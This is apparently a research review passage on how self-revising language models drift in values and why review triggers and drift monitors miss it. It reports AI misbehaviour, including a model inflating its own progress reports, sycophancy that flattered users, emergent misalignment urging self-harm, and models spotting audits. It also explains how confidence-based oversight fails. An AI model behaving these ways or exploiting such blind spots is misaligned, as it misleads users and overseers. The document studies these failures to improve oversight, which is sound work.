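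Models can also become consistently wrong without reinforcement learning. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Kaya and colleagues (2026) had a model read charts, took the majority of eight answers as the label for each chart, and fine-tuned the model on those labels. This is closer than reinforcement learning to how a self-revising model would learn from pseudo-labels. On two kinds of chart that were not in the training data, accuracy fell by 8.4 to 18.8 points in all five runs. On the kinds that were in the training data, accuracy fell in three runs and rose by about a point or less in the other two. Where the original majority was wrong, as with many scatter plots, the model repeated its wrong answers more consistently after fine-tuning, although the size of this effect varied between runs.

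Kaya and colleagues also measured how well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones. Agreement became less reliable on the kinds of chart used in training and slightly more reliable on the new kinds. The decline would matter more in a revision loop, because the cases that reviewers need to find are often the ones the model has trained on.

### Buying true labels for a fifth of the problems

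None of these experiments gave people a chance to step in. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, came closest to testing the review rules of a self-revising model. They trained models by majority vote but obtained the true answer for 20% of the problems, and compared several ways of choosing those problems.

They first confirmed that wrong labels cause the collapse. When they left out every problem whose majority answer was wrong, the model remained stable. They then tried three rules for choosing problems without knowing the correct answers. One chose at random, another chose the problems with the most widely spread answers (entropy), and the third chose those whose solutions had the lowest average probability. The last two are versions of the low-confidence trigger.

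In a preliminary comparison, Wang and colleagues made selection easier by applying these three rules only to problems whose majority answer was wrong. A developer could not do this without already knowing the answers. Training still collapsed under all three.

A fourth rule largely prevented the collapse. It chose the problems where the true answer would change the training signal most. In this kind of training, a solution's score is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. The rule computes a list of scores from the majority answer, $\tilde{A}$, and another from the true answer, $A$, and measures the distance between them:

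$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert .$$

Suppose seven of eight solutions end in 12, one ends in 15, and 15 is right. The true answer then reverses every score, and $s$ takes its largest possible value, about 5.7. An entropy rule would give this problem low priority because the model is nearly unanimous. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the answers are scattered and the winning one has only two of eight votes. An entropy rule would pick that problem early, but its $s$ is lower, at 4.4. This may be one reason spread alone was a poor guide.

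Computing $s$ requires the true answer, so the rule can't be used in practice. Wang and colleagues therefore built CARE, a pair of small classifiers that learn from the labels obtained so far, using signals such as the model's internal state, the spread of its answers and the length of its solutions. One classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, and CARE trains the model on the majority answers for the 10% to 25% of problems that look most reliable. For the remaining problems, the other classifier predicts how many of the solutions that give other answers are right, which CARE uses to estimate $s$. CARE requests labels for the problems with the highest estimates and drops the rest. Each new label improves the classifiers.

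The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics tests and on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth.

| How the model got its labels | Maths, 1.7B model | Maths, 4B | Maths, 8B | Logic, 4B | Logic, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 | 4.5 | 12.4 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 26.3 | 9.4 |
| 20% true labels, random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
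| 20%, by entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 12.8 | 29.8 |
| 20%, by solution probability | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 | 12.8 | 17.8 |
| 20%, by true value of $s$ | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 | 71.4 | 82.9 |
| 20%, by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 85.3 | 91.0 |
| True labels for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 90.2 | 92.7 |

In mathematics, using either uncertainty rule to choose what to label was hardly better than adding no labels. On the logic puzzles, the uncertainty rules did worse than majority votes alone with the 4B model but better with the 8B model. CARE came within about five points of full labelling in every column. Choosing by the true value of $s$ was less reliable than the graphs of collapse suggest, since on the smallest model it did no better in mathematics than random choice.

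A model's own uncertainty was a poor guide to which cases to review, even when many could be reviewed, but a classifier trained on outside labels to predict the model's errors could choose them well. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because CARE dropped more than half of the problems, while the other rules kept training on majority answers for the 80% of problems without outside labels. All the other rules improved when Wang and colleagues removed those unverified answers. The choice of problems to label still mattered, because CARE did worse when it labeled a random selection of the problems it had flagged as unreliable.

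Two features of CARE would limit its use against moral drift. First, if all eight solutions give the same wrong answer, every score is zero under both labels, so $s$ is zero and CARE does not request the true answer. This makes sense for training, since a unanimous group provides no learning signal, but CARE would also request no labels in a domain where the model always gives the same wrong verdict. Second, CARE requests labels only for problems its classifiers flag as unreliable, so the classifiers are not corrected when they classify a wrong answer as reliable. Dasgupta and Hsu described the same sampling bias, but in the model itself rather than in the classifiers that check it.

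Reviewing a fifth of 50,000 moral cases would also take 10,000 reviews, twenty times the budget of 500 per version assumed earlier. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models would need fewer reviews, but nobody has tested how many fewer.

### Differences between these experiments and moral revision

Mathematical answers are easy to check, so Wang and colleagues could get labels that were almost always right, whereas people disagree about many moral cases. In mathematics, automatic checks can also replace people. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that accepts a majority answer only if a proof-checking program confirms it, and this worked about as well as training on true answers. They also describe a less reliable checking tool. Only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were right, but using it to adjust the weight of each vote still improved training. There is no proof checker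 for moral verdicts, so the outside signal has to come from people.

The concern with a revision loop is that a model becomes wrong about one domain and stays sensible elsewhere. This would be harder to notice than the most dramatic failures, such as giving every moral case the same verdict, which any spot check would catch. It is also closer to what Lin and colleagues found in individual problems and to He and colleagues' 32 hardened errors.

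The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model and most use mathematics. Several central results rest on a single run. Some early gains may partly reflect memorised test problems, but memorisation cannot explain the later collapse. When given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model that Shafayat and colleagues used could reproduce the rest more than half the time, which suggests that it had seen the test before.

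Most moral revision loops would probably push less hard towards consistency than majority voting, which rewards only agreement, hundreds of times in a row. A loop built on self-criticism rewards verdicts that survive criticism, and a developer might run it for only twenty versions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' tournament lowered accuracy on fables only slightly, though it was also short.

Loops that pass on old verdicts as examples, without any training, may do even less harm. *Confidence and Correctness Are Indistinguishable to a Prompted Model on Multimodal Geometry* (2026) tested such a loop for four rounds with two models, Claude Haiku and Pixtral-12B. In one version, each model carried forward the examples it was most confident about, and in the other, the examples it had got right. The choice made no measurable difference to accuracy, calibration or confidence in wrong answers,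 so selecting by confidence did no visible harm. Average confidence in wrong answers was 70% for Claude Haiku and 94% for Pixtral, and examples that the researchers had verified as correct did not lower it.

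## Experiments in which a model's values change over repeated rounds

Researchers can study how values change by giving a model a known value, training it repeatedly and measuring the value after each round. In these experiments, values changed a lot when something in the loop kept selecting for them, and mostly stayed the same otherwise.

### How a judge's preferences move a value

In July 2026 a researcher ran such an experiment on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, after training some copies to prefer risky gambles and others to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it ranked highest. The model then trained on those two, and the researcher measured the value again on prompts kept out of training. For the copies trained to prefer risky gambles, the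 researcher measured the share of answers that chose the risky option.

Two quantities predicted most of what happened. The spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers to a prompt. The agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. The kept answers differ from the whole pool by roughly their product, and training moves the model to about where the kept answers are, so

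$$\text{change in the value} \approx \text{spread} \times \text{agreement}.$$

Suppose three of the six answers gamble. The average and the spread are then both 0.5. A judge that always prefers gambling has an agreement of 1 and keeps two gambling answers, which raises the average by 0.5. With an agreement of 0.2, the expected rise is 0.1. If all six answers gamble, the spread is zero and no judge can change the average, because every answer it could keep is a gambling one.

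Across 367 rounds, the product accounted for 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the pool. Measurements from the first round alone also predicted where a whole run would end, with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. Most of the movement came early. The value was on average 0.31 from its starting point after one round and 0.43 after four.

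The forecast fails when the judge's agreement changes during a run, which can happen because training keeps changing the answers the judge sees. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, the value rose in some and fell in others.

The rule gives a rough check on the example of the deceptive doctor, where the grade fell by 0.2 points per version. A spread of one point and an agreement of 0.2 would produce that drop. But the GPT-4 model mentioned earlier had a spread of only 0.06 to 0.14 points in its moral ratings. With a spread of 0.1, even a judge that always preferred the more lenient grade would lower it by only about 0.1 points per round. The drop in the example is therefore probably too fast to come from selection among grades alone, although arguments about a case may vary more than the grades do.

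### What a disagreement trigger would have seen

The July experiment involved no human reviewers, but the same procedure can be worked through for a moral verdict. Suppose 95% of a model's answers call the doctor's lie wrong, the judge always prefers answers that call it permissible, and the model moves exactly to the average of the two answers kept from each six. With $\tau$ at 80% and $\delta$ at 0.3, the expected course is:

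| Round | Answers that call the lie wrong | Confidence in the majority verdict | Trigger that fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | none |
| 1 | 85% | 85% | none |
| 2 | 58% | 58% | low confidence |
| 3 | 12% | 88% | version difference |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | none |

Selection needs some disagreement among the answers, and a low-confidence trigger based on repeated samples detects that same disagreement. A judge therefore can't move a yes-or-no verdict from one side to the other without a period in which the trigger could flag the case, which agrees with the earlier derivation. By round 4, though, the answers no longer disagree, and a developer who starts monitoring then sees a model that is certain and no longer changing. The case might also go unreviewed during the one period when it could be flagged, because only 500 cases can be reviewed and, in the earlier example, cases below 55%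 filled the low-confidence queue.

A loss of spread also makes the new value hard to reverse. In one run where the answers had become nearly uniform, the researcher added answers from the original model to the pool, which restored the spread and let the judge move the value again. In another run, the value had climbed almost to the top of the scale, and a new judge that always preferred the safe option reversed the climb. Each result comes from a single experiment. Adding the original model's answers might help a moral loop by giving the judge dissenting verdicts to choose from and giving reviewers a disagreement to notice.

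### Traits that grow although nobody rewards them

The judge in these runs compared whole answers, and its taste in gambles may have been incidental. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show why that makes no difference. Let $s$ be the amount of some trait in an answer, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. If the trait can be read from the text, its average level $T$ changes by

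$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the rule about spread and agreement is a special case. A trait can increase even if the developer never meant to reward it, as long as it occurs more often in the answers that training favours.

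Soubki and colleagues tested this on a very small model that learned multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Training had strengthened the tendency to follow hints because it coincided with correct answers. In a moral loop that rewards well-argued verdicts, leniency could grow in the same way if lenient verdicts happened to be better argued.

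When a model trains on a fair sample of its own answers, the covariance averages to zero, for the same reason that the pushes on its confidence cancel. This helps explain why traits rarely grew when Roe and colleagues used plain self-training. The few increases did not reliably recur. When they repeated one run in which superstitious optimism had grown, changing only the random seed for the later rounds, the trait grew in none of ten attempts. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten.

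Their preference training did select, because each round pushed the model towards the latest version's answers and away from the original model's. Traits grew across a wide range of settings while the answers mostly remained coherent, which comes closest to the feared pattern of a model that changes while still seeming to work. But the model's answers became more varied at first, so a trigger based on disagreement might have fired. The growth almost disappeared when every round restarted from the original model. A developer of a self-revising model could therefore train each new version from the original model on the latest verdicts, although any bias in those verdicts would carry over.

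### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Some loops change only a model's instructions, not its parameters. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six commercial models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the instructions a model reads before every conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one and tested it in conversations with a copy of itself. It could then adopt the draft, reject it or declare the work finished. The 54 runs covered three directives: improve yourself, make yourself happier, or do whatever you like. Runs could last up to 20 rounds, except for one GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to 101.

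The values in the prompts were stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of each model's nine runs, and the models' first prompts already included them. No model adopted a value that favoured deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power. These results are evidence that repeated self-revision does not inevitably corrupt a model's values.

The strength of that evidence depends on the length of the runs. The two Claude models always ended their own runs, after about three rounds on average, so they had little time to drift. The other four models usually went on much longer, and their wording changed a good deal. Across all six models, 22 of the 54 runs at some point dropped the vocabulary of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier prompt had contained. In one run where GPT-4o was told to make itself happier, it had stopped describing itself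 as an AI by the tenth round.

In its long run, GPT-4o repeatedly reported major advances in empathy and ethics. For each of 20 sampled steps, Stroganov generated two answers to one of the model's own test questions, one under the old prompt and one under the new. GPT-4o, running on the old prompt, then chose the better answer twice, with the order reversed the second time. Its choice flipped with the order in all 20 cases, so it never reliably preferred the new prompt's answer. GPT-5.1 did worse, reliably preferring the old prompt's answer in 8 of 18 comparisons and the new prompt's in 3. None of the six models' 631 notes and justifications raised the possibility that an apparent improvement was due to chance.

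The 20 ties do not show that GPT-4o's moral verdicts stayed the same, because a judge can find two answers equally good even when they reach opposite verdicts. Each comparison also covered only one step, so small changes could have added up unnoticed, just as they can with the version-difference trigger. Only 4% of the test conversations that GPT-4o wrote while improving itself involved morally difficult cases.

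More fundamentally, Stroganov measured the values in the prompts, not how the models behave. The prompts can include praise for honesty in every one of a hundred rounds while the model given them becomes more willing to excuse the deceptive doctor.

### When narrow training changes values broadly

Training on one subject can change a model's values on others. When the change is harmful, researchers call it emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and afterwards it sometimes advised users to electrocute themselves or argued for wiping out humanity. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, define emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training, and that is not merely a loss of ability. They tested eight open models on thirteen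 harmful datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with harmless answers, and these models showed almost no such increase.

A revision loop might concentrate on one domain, and a mistaken leniency there could spread to others, although the loop would not normally train on deliberately bad data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports that a model can learn to misbehave only within the subject of its training, but that confining the misbehavior to that subject takes an extra penalty. General misalignment fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbances.

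*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage varied by question, with one model's average harmlessness score ranging from 73 to 99 out of 100. How the model represented a question before the training predicted 20% to 50% of this variation. A similar prediction might help developers choose which moral cases to review, since it doesn't rely on the model's confidence after the change.

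It is less clear how easily training can undo the damage. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored a model's alignment with a few hundred harmless examples. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment and found that most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length. A developer who corrects a drifted model with a small batch of human verdicts should therefore test whether its judgment has changed, not just its style.

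### Whether changed values show up as doubt

The low-confidence trigger would be more likely to catch a change in a model's values if the model became less certain whenever they changed. *What do Uncertainty Lens tell about Emergent Misalignment?* found that misaligned models were significantly more uncertain than the original models. This is evidence that a broad change in values can come with higher uncertainty.

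However, a control model trained on harmless data was about as uncertain, so the extra uncertainty seems to come from training on unfamiliar material, whatever its moral quality. A developer who treated rising uncertainty as a sign of drift would also flag harmless updates. Uncertainty also may not rise in a revision loop, because the model trains on its own writing, which is already familiar. In Sumit and colleagues' loop, the model became more confident with each round.

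The pattern of uncertainty was more informative than its amount. The study measured entropy at every word and found that in misaligned models, high entropy was more likely to follow high entropy, and low to follow low. It interprets the runs of high entropy as hesitation about how to behave rather than between synonyms. A short verdict such as "wrong" has too few words for this measure, but the measure could be applied to the reasoning before the verdict.

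There is also some evidence that training changes models most where they are confident. *MENTIS* (2026) measured how far alignment training rotated the internal directions that two models used to process a text. The rotation tended to be larger in contexts where the models were less uncertain, though the correlation was weak in one model (−0.16) and moderate in the other (−0.39). These results concern internal representations, not verdicts. If verdicts followed the same pattern, people who were asked only about uncertain cases would tend to miss the largest changes.

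A model's values can change for a time without affecting its answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes models trained on medical advice with an increasing share of subtly harmful examples. When one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as after training on correct advice alone, even when three quarters of the examples were harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour steadily worsened as the harmful share grew, and readings of its internal state shifted steadily too. A developer who tests moral verdicts only with reasoning on could therefore miss drift that appears when someone turns reasoning off to save money. Running the test cases both ways would reveal it.

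### Measuring drift from the text of answers

Developers can also ignore confidence and measure how much a model's answers have changed. The *SAHOO* framework compares each version with the first using a Goal Drift Index, a weighted sum of four measures, and raises an alarm when the index exceeds 0.44.

| Measure | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The embeddings of the old and new answers (lists of numbers that represent meaning) | 0.38 |
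| Distributional | The embeddings of recent answers as a group | 0.29 |
| Structural | Length, number of lines, lists and other formatting | 0.21 |
| Lexical | How often each word occurs | 0.12 |

None of the four measures is based on the verdict. Suppose a model's 50-word answer about the deceptive doctor stays the same except that "wrong" becomes "permissible". The structural measure is zero and the lexical one is 0.02. If the two embeddings have unit length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the semantic measure is 0.05. Even if all recent answers moved equally far, which would make the distributional measure about 0.45, the index would be only about 0.15. If instead the verdict stays the same but the answer doubles in length and becomes a bulleted list, the structural measure alone can add as much as 0.21 to the index, so a change in length and layout could score higher than a reversed moral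 judgment.

*SAHOO* followed a small Qwen model through up to 20 rounds of revising its work on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, but did not test the index on moral questions. The average index stayed below the alarm level in all three areas, including truthfulness, where it was 0.35. Yet separate rule checks recorded 170 violations on the truthfulness tasks, more than half of them fabrications. Developers would need such checks for moral verdicts as well, but *SAHOO* acknowledges that explicit rules are hard to write for many ethical properties. Its claims about stability need some caution, because it gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

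Human experts labelled examples of drift to set the four weights, so a developer could set them again using moral cases. That would probably reduce the weight on formatting, but a measure of general similarity would still change only slightly when one decisive word changes.

*Value Drifts* (2025) tracks values more directly, by estimating the probability that a model takes each possible stance on a topic throughout training. It uses questions adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote. It also records how early in training each probability nears its highest or lowest point, which would show whether a value moves mostly at the start, as in the July experiment. In the doctor's case, this method would detect a fall in the probability of "wrong" however the model worded its answer, but only if the case were on the list of topics.

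## Studies of moral judgment and version changes in released models

Most of the experiments so far used small models trained for the purpose. Studies of released models can show how the systems people use behave, including whether a model's confidence separates disputed moral cases from agreed ones and how much can change between versions before anyone notices. But because companies revised those models with their own aims and with human feedback, these studies cannot show that a model drifts by learning from its own verdicts.

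### Confidence on moral dilemmas

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, gave 32 open models 9,000 variants of the trolley problem, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Each variant isolated one of nine moral dimensions, such as more people against fewer, or swerving against staying on course. The researchers started the model's answer with the word "Case" and read off the probabilities that "1" or "2" came next. If $p$ is the probability of the likelier choice, the model's uncertainty is the binary entropy

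$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 for an even split, 0.72 at 80% confidence and 0 at certainty.

Uncertainty depended mostly on which model was answering and much less on the moral dimension. Google's Gemma models tended to be confident whatever the dilemma, while Meta's Llama models tended to be unsure. In a large online survey that used the same kind of dilemma, people strongly preferred to save more lives but were much less certain whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most of the models were about equally confident on both questions.

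A trigger that flags answers below 80% confidence could therefore send reviewers a large share of one model's dilemmas and few of another's, without picking out the disputed ones in either. The comparison with people is loose because it sets disagreement within a surveyed population against the uncertainty of a single model, measured by entropy. None of the models had more than about 70 billion parameters, so the largest current ones may behave differently.

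Kwon and colleagues also randomly switched off 10% of the models' attention weights, which control how much each word influences the others. In 24 of the 32 models, this moved the choices closer to people's. The researchers attribute the change to reduced overconfidence, but the average uncertainty per dilemma hardly changed. Instead, the choices became more evenly split between the two options and depended more on the dilemma. Switching off weights may simply have weakened a tendency to favour "1" or "2". A trigger based on the uncertainty of each individual case would probably have selected about as many cases as before.

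Somewhat newer models give more one-sided answers than people do. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* compared 22 models with 132 people on 20 dilemmas, sampling each model 60 times per dilemma. People split fairly evenly on 12 of the 20, with between 30% and 70% choosing a given option. None of the GPT or Claude 4.5 models split that evenly on more than four. GPT-5.1 matched people's overall leaning on only nine dilemmas, and it was often nearly certain where it differed.

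Whether such a model is overconfident depends on what counts as right. Suppose 60% of people, after careful thought, would break a promise to help a friend. A model that always breaks the promise should be fully confident if the majority verdict is right, but only 60% confident if confidence should reflect how people divide. A review trigger based on the first standard would miss many controversies, while one based on the second would send all of them to reviewers. In a settled domain, almost everyone gives the same verdict, so the two standards nearly coincide and confident disagreement with people is an error under either. These dilemmas were chosen for their difficulty, so they provide little evidence of how often such errors occur in settled domains.

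### Confidence in a word instead of a verdict

A model's confidence can also come from the form of the question. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 dilemmas to ten frontier models in more than 1.3 million trials. Huang sometimes asked whether the model approved of an act and sometimes whether it opposed the act. Huang also varied the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels.

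With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended strongly to answer "no" and, less strongly, to choose whichever option came last. Together, these biases measured 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Suppose a model with this habit answers "no" with 95% confidence when asked whether it approves of the doctor's lie, and again when asked whether it opposes it. Neither answer alone would set off the low-confidence trigger, but combining them would put the model's support for the lie at 50% and send the case to a reviewer.

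Asking a question both ways does not remove every bias. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias on the usual reversed-question test, but when Huang used neutral labels, it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. A more reliable method was to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify it. Two different classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both scored. A developer could apply the triggers to decisions classified this way, though each decision would require an extra model call.

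A model may easily change even a verdict it holds confidently. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested whether social pressure, such as an appeal to authority, changed models' answers. When models started with more than 90% confidence, pressure toward a wrong answer succeeded on 41.2% of moral questions and 19.3% of factual ones. On moral questions, models yielded to pressure toward the right answer about as often as to pressure toward the wrong one. The comparison at high confidence was exploratory and covered only six models. If it holds more widely, a persuasive argument in the critique step could overturn a verdict that the trigger had treated as safe. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues likewise describe the models in their self-judged tournament as "decisive but pliable".

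### Small changes of wording that change the meaning

A model can agree closely with people on familiar cases and still miss what matters in a new one. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reworded 30 short scenarios from earlier moral psychology studies, changing a few words in each to alter its meaning. A total of 374 people rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times.

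The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. Rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. The table shows four of the pairs.

| Original, then reworded | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average | Standard deviation of GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
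| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him, then to shave him | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 | 0.04, then 0.17 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully, then rightfully, convicted prisoners | 2.60, then −1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 | 0.11, then 0.07 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win, then running the course to win | −2.51, then 1.22 | −3.80, then −3.90 | 0.16, then 0.02 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats, then rats | −2.78, then 1.24 | −3.96, then −1.59 | 0.06, then 0.36 |

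GPT-4o-mini rated an honest marathon runner almost as harshly as the scale allows, and its ten ratings were nearly identical. A trigger based on disagreement among repeated samples would not have flagged this case. In a self-revising model, good agreement on well-known examples could make a whole domain look settled when the model has learned only how such cases are usually worded.

The spread of the ratings grew after rewording in 22 of the 30 scenarios, so ranking cases by spread might have helped reviewers find some of the errors. But the spread never exceeded 0.6 points on a reworded scenario, and it was especially small for the prisoner and marathon scenarios, where GPT-4o-mini's ratings were furthest from people's.

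Some of the reworded scenarios were absurd, such as a man who stops his wife from leaving Earth, and people disagreed more about many of them. People's ratings of freeing rightfully convicted prisoners averaged −1.35 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.93. Quick answers to an online survey are also a weak substitute for considered judgment. All four models are now old, and newer ones may well be more sensitive to the wording of such sentences.

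Models can also make the opposite mistake, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found with their retold dilemmas. A model can be too sensitive to wording in one case and not sensitive enough in another. Giving a model the same text many times reveals neither problem. Developers could instead test models on pairs of cases for which people have said whether the difference should matter.

### The same model name a year later

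Researchers often test employers for discrimination by sending them applications that differ only in a few details, such as the applicant's name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) used this method on models deciding whether and how much to invest in a startup. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's gender, apparent origin and university varied. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to models from five companies.

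Of the four models in the first audit, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. The next table shows how some features of a founder affected the amount GPT-4.1 invested. Each figure is the difference between average amounts divided by their standard deviation, and a positive figure means the model invested more.

| Feature of the founder | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
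|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with American | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Female | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, and a joint test of nine such effects found that their pattern had changed ($p = 0.005$). No single change passed the strictest test, which accounted for differences between individual names and for the number of comparisons. The evidence that the overall pattern changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular bias did.

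GPT-4.1 invested in every founder in both years. A trigger that compared only its yes-or-no decisions would have found no change, even though the average advantage for founders from elite universities fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. Comparing only the amounts given to funded founders can also mislead. In the first audit, DeepSeek's model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With its successor, that gap fell to about €9,000, but the gap in the chance of getting any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points.

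The advantage for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across all five companies. Facchini does not claim the advantage is unfair, since a degree may be relevant to an investor. But if it were a moral error, a committee of these models would not have exposed it.

Nobody knows why GPT-4.1 changed. According to Facchini, OpenAI's documentation says infrastructure changes can alter a model's output a few times a year, but there is no documented case of this happening to GPT-4.1 between the audits. The 2025 data also don't include which model answered each call. Facchini developed the main hypotheses after seeing the first two rounds of data, so the result needs to be tested on new data.

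Some apparent drift may be ordinary variation between runs. The elite-university effect in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, but with only one repeat, Facchini could not tell whether the model had changed. A developer needs several runs of the same version, on different days, to know how large a difference must be to indicate a change in the model.

A model's answers can be steady within a day and still change between days. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) describes an accidental example, in which a fixed version of GPT-4o answered "yes" to a trolley question 30.3% of the time on 5 March and 14% on 14 March, with steady rates within each session. If a developer had counted every answer except "yes" as a "no", confidence in "no" would have risen from about 70% to 86%. With the thresholds used earlier, the case would have left the review queue without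 setting off the version-difference trigger. However, the likely cause was a change in safety filtering or another part of the service, and many of the answers other than "yes" were refusals to engage, which are not evidence of the model's moral view.

Facchini used identical prompts, which makes the comparison over time more convincing but does not establish how biased a model is in general. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage and found that being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic feature. The models also identified transparent audits as audits almost every time, so their answers may not reflect how they treat real applicants.

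Developers who run a revision loop on their own computers know when they have changed the model. They can't be sure when a model changes if they rent it from another company as a critic or an outside standard of comparison. From 8 October 2026, for example, Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in a changelog. If the comparison model changes, a developer may see drift where there is none, or miss drift when both models drift in the same direction.

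### Values that differ between successive models

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, compares the values three Claude models expressed in 309,815 real conversations about subjective matters. A Claude-based tool marked which of 339 values appeared in each conversation, and the researchers condensed the results into four axes, including warmth to rigour and deference to caution. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that they would not mistake differences in what people asked for differences between models.

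Claude Opus 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.09 standard deviations, while its successor, Opus 4.7, leaned towards caution by 0.24, a gap of 0.33. If both models' conversations follow similar bell curves, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 conversation only about 59% of the time. A reviewer who compared a few pairs would probably miss the shift, but averages over roughly 100,000 conversations per model show it clearly.

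The axis from warmth to rigour resembles the choice between kindness and candour in the example of the deceptive doctor. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth, often comforting and encouraging users, while Opus 4.7 was more likely to challenge their assumptions. But a warm answer can still condemn the lie, so we can't infer from these results whether the models would judge it differently. The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in expressed values, so a model's values could easily change in ways that none of them measures. Claude also labelled the values, so any bias it shares with the Claude models it assessed could go unnoticed.

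Claude's responses also varied by language, expressing more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigour in English and Russian. A developer who re-runs moral cases only in English could miss a change in how the model answers in other languages.

A company may have intended the differences between its released versions. Anthropic thinks character training, which shapes a model's personality, probably contributed to the differences between its models, but it also found variation it had not deliberately chosen. It suggests measuring models' value profiles before and after each release to flag unexpected shifts. To decide whether a shift is unexpected, developers need a record of what they meant to change.

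Even a change in an intended direction can go too far. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to current ones, with pairs of matching résumés and found that racial and gender bias had reversed direction between generations. Companies may well have meant to reduce the original bias, but presumably not to replace it with the opposite one. With a self-revising model, we may not be able to infer even this much about intention, because a verdict can change without anyone deciding that it should.

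### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training on their ratings can favour flattery even if nobody intends it. Soubki and colleagues describe this mechanism.

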